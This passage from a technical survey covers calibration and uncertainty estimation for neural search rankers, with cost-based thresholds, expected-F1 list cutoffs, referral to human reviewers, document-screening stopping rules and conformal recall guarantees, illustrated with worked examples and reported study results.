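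Fine-tuning with the calibrated softmax gave a worse ECE than Platt scaling and damaged the ranking. It used only 97 training queries, far fewer than the loss was designed for, so the result shows how the loss performs on small collections and doesn't count against the loss itself. For a developer with about a hundred judged queries, fitting a simple map such as Platt scaling is safer than fine-tuning. Explanations require several language model outputs for every pair, which is too slow for live search, according to the paper.

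### Wrong labels in the training data

*Calibrating Language Models for Neural Ranking under Noisy Supervision with Relaxed Labels* (Sharma, Vollmers and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) studies dual encoders trained on data with mistakes. It replaces the relevant candidate with the most similar wrong one in up to 5% of the training queries, then compares a standard pairwise loss with label smoothing and with label relaxation, which accepts any probability within a range. With a relaxation of 0.2, the loss is zero if the labelled candidate's probability is at least 0.8. Below that, the loss is the divergence from 0.8, which is 0.09 for a probability of 0.6. Ordinary log loss would keep falling as the probability rose from 0.8 towards 1, so training would push the encoder towards certainty even when the label is wrong.

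The comparison with label smoothing is weak because smoothing, in Sharma and colleagues' formula, multiplies the whole pairwise loss by the constant 1 − ε, which does not move its minimum.

Relaxation made rankings more robust on the largest dataset, MS MARCO. With 5% wrong labels, the encoder E5 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91 with relaxation and 0.68 with the standard loss. Relaxation did not help on every one of the four datasets, and for BERT the standard loss or smoothing was often better.

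| E5, reported calibration error | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Label relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, no wrong labels | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MS MARCO, 5% wrong labels | 0.315 | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Mintaka (questions about entities), no wrong labels | 0.291 | 0.292 | 0.281 |
| Mintaka, 5% wrong labels | 0.311 | 0.260 | 0.242 |

Sharma and colleagues doubt that ECE is a suitable measure here, and their formula is a further reason for doubt, because it averages the absolute difference between each score and its 0-or-1 label, whereas ECE compares the average score with the average label within each bin. If 30% of pairs are relevant, a calibrated score of 0.3 for every pair has an error of 0.42 by this formula, while a score of 0 for every pair has an error of 0.30. The probabilities also come from a softmax over each query's candidates, so relaxation constrains the offset between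 queries no more than any other ranking loss does.

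## Estimating uncertainty about single scores and deciding with them

A calibrated score of 0.5 can mean that the passage is ambiguous or that it is of a kind unfamiliar to the model, so a system that has to tell these cases apart needs a second number. Most methods get it by scoring the same query-passage pair with several slightly different versions of the model and measuring how much the scores differ.

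Suppose M versions give a pair the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with mean p̄. The variance of the yes-or-no label then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

The first part, the average uncertainty within each version, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the disagreement between versions, estimates epistemic uncertainty. If five versions all return 0.5 for an ambiguous passage, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If they return 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an unfamiliar one, the parts are 0.17 and 0.08, which also total 0.25.

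The split depends on having versions of the model that have learned different things. If five models have all learned the same shortcut, they will agree even on a passage that none of them can score reliably, and the second part of the uncertainty will be close to 0.

### How the methods work

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. To estimate uncertainty, they leave it on, score the same pair T times, and use the mean of the scores as the probability and their variance as the uncertainty. This requires no extra training, but it takes T runs of the network instead of one. Restricting dropout to the last layers takes much less computation, because the system runs the encoder once and repeats only those layers. The variance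 then reflects only uncertainty about how to turn the encoder's vector into a score, not uncertainty about the vector itself.

An ensemble consists of M models trained on the same data from different random starting points. It uses the mean and variance of their scores in the same way, but requires training M models and running all of them on every pair. The classical counterpart is bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training texts, drawn with replacement. Logistic regression with penalised weights needs these samples to produce different models, because its result does not depend on the starting point.

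A Bayesian last layer replaces the fixed weights of the final layer with a probability distribution. The Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If h is the encoder's vector for a pair, the logit has the variance

s² = hᵀH⁻¹h

For log loss, H is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)h_i h_iᵀ over the training pairs, plus a term for any penalty on the weights. Statisticians use the same formula for the standard error of a logistic regression's prediction, with word counts in place of encoder vectors. In the simplest case, the model's only input is whether a text belongs to a group, and half of the group's n training texts are relevant. The model then gives each text in the group a score of 0.5, and the standard error of the logit is 2/√n. With 10 texts, the 95% interval around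 that score runs from 0.22 to 0.78, and with 1,000 texts it runs from 0.47 to 0.53.

A common approximation accounts for this variance by replacing σ(z) with σ(z/√(1 + πs²/8)). For a logit z of 3 with a standard error s of 2, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The method needs one pass over the training data to compute H and a small calculation for each new pair. When the features are word counts, words that never occurred in training are not included, so a text full of them can have a small standard error. The share of unknown words is a simple additional check.

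Distance methods measure how far a pair's vector lies from the vectors of the training pairs, for example by the average distance to the ten nearest ones. They need one run of the encoder and a nearest-neighbour search. The variance hᵀH⁻¹h is also such a distance, since it is large in directions where the training vectors varied little. Distances help only if unfamiliar texts have unusual vectors. He et al. argued that fine-tuning moves texts from different sources closer together, so vectors from the original pretrained encoder may work better.

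Users of a hosted decision model see only its output, so the only one of these methods they can use is distance, computed with vectors from another encoder. Repeating the request is not a substitute, because it measures how much the service's answers vary, not how much evidence the model has. When Zhuang and colleagues sent 300 pairs to Jev three more times, its probabilities changed by an average of 0.010.

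### BERT rankers under changed conditions

Penha and Hauff tested dropout and ensembles on BERT rankers that choose the next reply in an online conversation from ten candidates. They trained one ranker on each of three collections: a Microsoft support forum, 14 Stack Exchange sites and an Ubuntu chat. They used BM25 to choose the wrong replies for training. They tested each ranker on its own collection, on the other two, and on its own collection with wrong replies chosen at random or by a sentence encoder instead of by BM25.

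On test data with equal numbers of right and wrong replies, the ordinary rankers had an average ECE of about 0.004 on the collection they were trained on, 0.017 on the others and 0.03 with new kinds of wrong replies. Ensembles reduced the ECE by 14% on average, and dropout reduced it by 10%. These are averages of percentages, and most of the errors were small to begin with. In absolute terms, the ensembles lowered the mean ECE from about 0.019 to 0.016. They raised the ECE in 3 of the 15 combinations of training and test data, and only 4 of the reductions were statistically significant.

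Penha and Hauff then used the variance to rank replies more cautiously. Their risk-aware score is

mean − b × variance − 2b × (sum of covariances with the replies ranked above)

They chose b, the strength of the penalty, on validation data. For ensembles, the penalty put the right reply first 2% more often on average than ranking by the mean alone. More than half of that average gain comes from one combination, the Ubuntu ranker with wrong replies chosen by the sentence encoder, where the gain was 16%. In that combination, the ordinary ranker put the right reply first in only 18% of cases, compared with 10% for a random order. In the six tests that changed only the collection, the penalty made no difference in four. It put the right reply first 5% more often in one of the other two and 3% less often in the other.

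The variance was more useful for detecting when none of the candidate replies was right. Penha and Hauff removed the right reply from half of the candidate lists and trained a random forest to detect these cases. They report that adding the dropout variances to the mean scores raised F1 by 33% on average, but their printed F1 values give about 28%. For the Ubuntu ranker with random wrong replies, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.94. On the ranker's own data, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.81. The variance therefore helped most when the test data differed from the training data, as one would expect of a measure of unfamiliarity.

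### Dropout in the last layers

Penha and Hauff's dropout method needs a full run of BERT for every sample. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* avoids this by adding two small layers to a ranker and applying dropout only to them. Drawing 100 extra samples then takes less than half a microsecond. The experiments used compact BERT rankers with two and four layers, trained on MS MARCO, and an older kind of neural ranker.

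The mean of 150 samples ranked passages about as well as the ordinary score. On the 2019 TREC queries, the pairwise calibration error fell from 0.70 to 0.47 for one BERT ranker and 0.51 for the other, which is still far too high to use the pairwise probabilities directly.

The paper also ranked passages by the average of only their highest or only their lowest samples. Both versions raised nDCG from 0.58 to about 0.60 for the smaller BERT ranker and 0.61 for the larger. The equal gains are odd, because averaging the highest samples rewards uncertain passages while averaging the lowest penalises them, so they are weak evidence that a ranker should avoid uncertain passages. Penha and Hauff, by contrast, found that rewarding uncertainty made their rankings significantly worse.

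The samples also improved a separate model that predicts where to cut off a ranked list. Its cuts reached 73.6% of the best possible F1 when it used only ordinary scores from the larger BERT ranker, and 79.9% when it also used the spread and shape of each passage's samples.

### A single softmax score as the baseline

A single run of a classifier gives some measure of uncertainty, since a score near 0.5 is less certain than one near 1. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared this score with last-layer dropout on five datasets. Dropout's repeated passes took 12 to 270 times as long as the single pass, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

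They also removed the least certain predictions and measured the macro-F1 of the rest, as if a person had taken over the removed texts. On newsgroup posts classified using BERT vectors, macro-F1 was 0.86 with all posts included. Removing the least certain 40% raised it to 0.974 with the plain score as the measure of certainty, 0.970 with the best dropout measure and 0.949 with the mean of the dropout samples. The plain score was thus at least as good as the dropout measures at identifying doubtful texts.

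When Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT vectors, however, the plain scores became highly overconfident, while the noise affected the dropout scores much less. This fits Penha and Hauff's finding that extra uncertainty estimates are most useful when conditions change, although artificial noise is not the same as a new subject or source.

### Weighting several encoders by their uncertainty

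*Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution* (Lim, Noh and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian last layer to combine dual encoders. For each query, the method weights encoder k in proportion to e^(−v_k/T), where v_k is the total variance of the encoder's vector and T controls how strongly variance affects the weight. The weighted average of the vectors represents the text. The method also divides each similarity by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the similarity.

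On five retrieval datasets, the uncertainty-weighted combination of three encoders averaged an nDCG@10 of 79.6 (on a scale to 100), compared with 77.8 for a plain average of their vectors, 78.5 for an average with fixed weights, and 77.0 for the best single encoder. In a separate test with encoders that specialised in different languages, replacing the uncertainty weights with equal ones lowered nDCG@10 from 59.7 to 48.5. Leaving out the division by √(1 + πs²/8) lowered it by only 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right encoder for each query rather than from correcting individual similarities.

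Lim and colleagues also measured calibration on a yes-or-no task built from MS MARCO. The Bayesian layer reduced the three encoders' ECE from 0.063–0.077 to 0.036–0.043. Computing similarities takes only 0.6% longer than with a plain ensemble, but every query still has to pass through all three encoders.

Across these studies, the extra uncertainty estimates were clearly better than the plain score for detecting unanswerable conversations and combining encoders. They brought small or inconsistent gains in ranking, and none in picking out doubtful texts from a familiar source. The calibration gains are less convincing because the studies compared against uncorrected scores. Averaging the scores of several versions pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, but temperature scaling does the same with one run per pair. A developer with labelled data should therefore try recalibration first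 and use repeated scoring only if unfamiliar texts are common.

### From costs to a threshold

The cost threshold for reading on down a ranked list also applies to acting on any single item, for example by showing it to a reviewer. With C₀ as the cost of a false alarm and C₁ as that of a miss, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₀ and leaving the item one of pC₁, so acting is cheaper when

pC₁ > (1 − p)C₀, or p > C₀/(C₀ + C₁)

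Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, derive a more general version that also gives value to correct decisions. If B is the benefit of rightly acting and G that of rightly leaving, the threshold becomes (C₀ + G)/(C₀ + G + C₁ + B). The threshold therefore depends only on the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision in each case.

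The rule relies on calibrated probabilities. If a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.8. A system that used Jev's native scores on the 2021 TREC data would then act on every pair scored above 0.9, although only 66% of these pairs are relevant. The average loss per pair would be 0.34 × 4 = 1.36, compared with 0.66 if the system left them alone.

Both expected losses are linear in p, so the decision depends only on the mean probability, not on how much p varies between versions of a model. If the system has to decide immediately, it makes the same decision for an ambiguous passage and an unfamiliar one when both have a mean of 0.5.

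### Cutting a ranked list by expected F1

Not every user can put a price on errors. A common alternative is to choose the number of results, k, that gives the highest F1. If R documents are relevant and the top k contain TP of them, F1 is 2TP/(k + R). Neither TP nor R is known in advance, but calibrated probabilities provide estimates of both. Zhuang and colleagues replace TP with the sum of the first k probabilities and R with the sum over all candidates:

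F(k) = 2 Σ_{i≤k} p_i / (k + Σ_i p_i)

The system returns the k documents for which F(k) is highest. Write S for the sum of the first k probabilities and R̂ for the sum of all. Adding the next document, with probability p, raises the value if

(S + p)/(k + 1 + R̂) > S/(k + R̂), which simplifies to p > S/(k + R̂) = F(k)/2

A document is therefore worth adding if its probability is more than half of the current F1 estimate. For example, five documents might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2.6. The F1 estimates for returning the top one to five documents are 0.50, 0.74, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.68, so the system returns three. The third document is added because 0.5 is more than half of 0.74, and the fourth is left out because 0.3 is less than half of 0.79.

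Zhuang and colleagues tested the rule on the 2021 data with native scores and with scores corrected using the 2019 data. They compared it with always returning ten documents and with the probability threshold that gave the best F1 on the 2019 data. The last column shows the F1 of the best cut for each query, chosen using the labels.

| Model | Top ten | Expected F1, native | Expected F1, corrected | Tuned threshold | Best possible cut |
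|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.733 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.443 | 0.549 | 0.566 | 0.557 | 0.743 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.451 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 0.741 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.439 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.725 |
| Clef-flash | 0.464 | 0.556 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.744 |
| Jev | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.638 | 0.630 | 0.778 |
| pplx-decider | 0.503 | 0.614 | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.790 |

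With corrected scores, Jev reached an F1 of 0.638, against 0.506 for a fixed top ten. Part of that gain came from returning more documents rather than from adapting the number to the query. Ten documents are too few for these data, and a fixed top 20 already reached 0.544, while the rule returned 26 on average. The rule was slightly better than the tuned threshold for five models and worse for MiniLM and monoT5. It depends on the sum of all the probabilities, so it does worse when they are too high or too low overall, and monoT5's 2019 correction fitted the 2021 data worst of all the models.

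The tuned threshold for corrected Jev scores was 0.30, close to half of the F1 it achieved (0.630), as the derivation predicts for calibrated scores. The main advantage of the expected-F1 rule is therefore that it requires no threshold tuning, although the correction still requires labelled data.

The test left out documents that no assessor had judged, so it doesn't show how the rule would perform on complete lists. The rule also works poorly when a search finds nothing useful. If all 100 candidates have a 0.01 probability of being relevant, F(k) keeps rising with k and the system returns the whole list, whereas a probability threshold of 0.1 would return nothing.

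### Referring doubtful items to a person

A system can also leave the decision to a person. If a review costs r and settles the question, it is worthwhile when r is less than the expected cost of the better automatic decision, which is the smaller of pC₁ and (1 − p)C₀. That is the case when

r/C₁ < p < 1 − r/C₀

If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.5, the system would discard items whose probability of relevance is below 0.056, refer those between 0.056 and 0.5 for review, and accept the rest. Without the option of review, it would accept items above 0.1, so the review range surrounds 0.1 and is not centred on 0.5.

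Distinguishing ambiguous from unfamiliar passages matters when a review brings better evidence but not a final answer. Suppose both kinds of error have a loss of 1, and an expert can find out which of the five versions of the model has the right probability, but not how a particular user would judge the passage. Without the expert, the expected loss is 0.5 for both passages. With the expert, it falls to the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.26, for the unfamiliar passage and stays at 0.5 for the ambiguous one. If the reviewer is the person whose judgment defines relevance, a review settles both cases, so distinguishing them has no benefit.

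Recalibration can change which items the system refers first, even if it preserves the ranking. Consider three pairs with native scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a system that refers the pairs closest to 0.5 first. It refers them in the order 0.6, 0.3, 0.9. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1 turns the scores into 0.52, 0.31 and 0.19, so the system now refers the pair that originally scored 0.9 first instead of last.

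Moving the threshold along with the scores, from 0.5 to σ(−1) = 0.27, would restore the original order of referral, at least when the system measures distance from the threshold in logits, because Platt scaling multiplies every such distance by the same slope. More flexible increasing maps keep the order on each side of the moved threshold but can change how the two sides interleave. But moving the threshold would usually be a mistake, because costs determine where it belongs on the probability scale and the new order of referral is one of the correction's improvements.

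### When to stop screening

People who screen documents for a legal case or a medical review also have to decide when to stop. Most stopping rules set a target recall, such as 70% or 95% of the relevant documents. Fletcher and Stevenson's decision-theoretic rules instead depend on whether the next document is likely to change the decision that the screening is meant to inform. For example, a patent adviser can advise against filing after finding just one earlier document that describes the invention.

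Let b be the current probability that such a document exists, and let C₁ and C₀ be the losses from wrongly filing and wrongly not filing, each relative to the right decision. Knowing the truth would save the smaller of bC₁ and (1 − b)C₀ on average, the same quantity that determines whether a referral is worthwhile. If ρ is the probability that the next document is relevant and c the cost of reading it, the adviser continues while

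ρ × min(bC₁, (1 − b)C₀) > c

Suppose b starts at 0.5, both losses are 0.5 and c is 0.001. If a suitable document exists, the top three results have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.02 of being suitable. If the first two turn out to be unsuitable, Bayes' theorem lowers b to (0.6 × 0.7)/(0.6 × 0.7 + 1) = 0.30. The chance that the third is suitable is then 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, and reading it is worth about 0.0009. This is less than c, so the adviser stops.

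Fletcher and Stevenson tested three variants on 1,000 patents, half of which had earlier documents in the collection that counted against them. BM25 ranked the documents, and isotonic regression turned its scores into probabilities. The table shows results for equal losses and c = 0.001. The first row shows the variant that averages ρ over the next few documents, so that a single unpromising result does not end the search.

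| Stopping rule | Documents read | Correct decisions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic, smoothed | 3.3 | 92.4% | 0.209 |
| Learned from recall targets | 31 | 94.6% | 0.192 |
| Always 100 documents | 100 | 95.8% | 0.129 |
| Certified recall | 2,148 | 100% | −1.898 |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a wrong decision is only as bad as reading 500 documents. Moving from the first rule to the last raises the share of correct decisions by 7.6 percentage points but requires reading about 2,145 more documents, which is worthwhile if a wrong decision is at least as bad as reading 28,000. That could well be true for a valuable patent, though the decision-theoretic rules would also require more reading if a wrong decision were that bad.

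The advantage was less consistent for medical reviews, where evidence builds up over many studies. The decision was whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases. With equal losses, the best of the three variants required reading 621 documents and led to the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a fixed 100 documents. But when weak evidence was enough to adopt a test, the fixed 100 gave the highest net utility. All these experiments used BM25, so they do not show how well the rules work with an encoder's probabilities.

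A simpler rule uses relevance probabilities only to order the documents. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, update the estimate of a test's accuracy after each relevant study and stop reading when its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold. Across 135 medical questions, this left 74% of the documents unread for decisions about sensitivity and 85% for decisions about false positives. These decisions matched those based on all the evidence in 93% and 97% of cases, respectively.

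For sensitivity, an existing rule that stops when relevant documents become rarer did better on both measures, with 75% unread and 98% agreement. The confidence rule was better at continuing when the evidence was insufficient, which the existing rule does not check. The confidence rule's 95% interval does not imply a 5% error rate, because a reviewer who checks it after every study has many chances to stop on a misleading result.

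### Conformal thresholds

A reviewer who needs a guaranteed recall can choose a threshold with a conformal method, which does not require calibrated scores. The reviewer takes n relevant pairs that the model did not train on and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of relevant pairs, the reviewer computes k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and keeps every new pair that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of these scores.

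With 99 relevant pairs and α = 0.05, k is 5. If a new relevant pair comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the pairs are ranked by score. Five of those positions are below the fifth-lowest score in the sample, so the chance of missing the new pair is at most 5%. This bound holds for any scorer, however badly calibrated, but a poor scorer needs a lower threshold, which lets through more irrelevant documents. With fewer than 19 relevant pairs, k is 0 at α = 0.05 and the reviewer has to keep everything.

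The 5% is an average over possible samples as well as new pairs. For a particular sample of 99, the true share of missed pairs could well be between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each query separately. A threshold can find every relevant passage for most queries but miss nearly all of them for a few. This is a real risk with dual encoders because their scores have a different offset for each query.

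A second threshold, set in the same way from non-relevant pairs, limits the share of them that the system accepts. If this threshold is the higher of the two, the system discards pairs that score below the lower one, accepts those that score above the higher one and refers the rest to a person. This limits each error rate separately, but not the number of referrals.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the sample and the new pairs would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails when the sample contains several passages from one query and the new pair comes from another. Choosing one relevant passage at random per query avoids the problem, but the guarantee then covers a random relevant passage from a new query, so queries with many relevant passages get no extra weight. A new retriever, subject or definition of relevance also breaks the assumption,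 and the reviewer then needs newly labelled pairs to reset the threshold.
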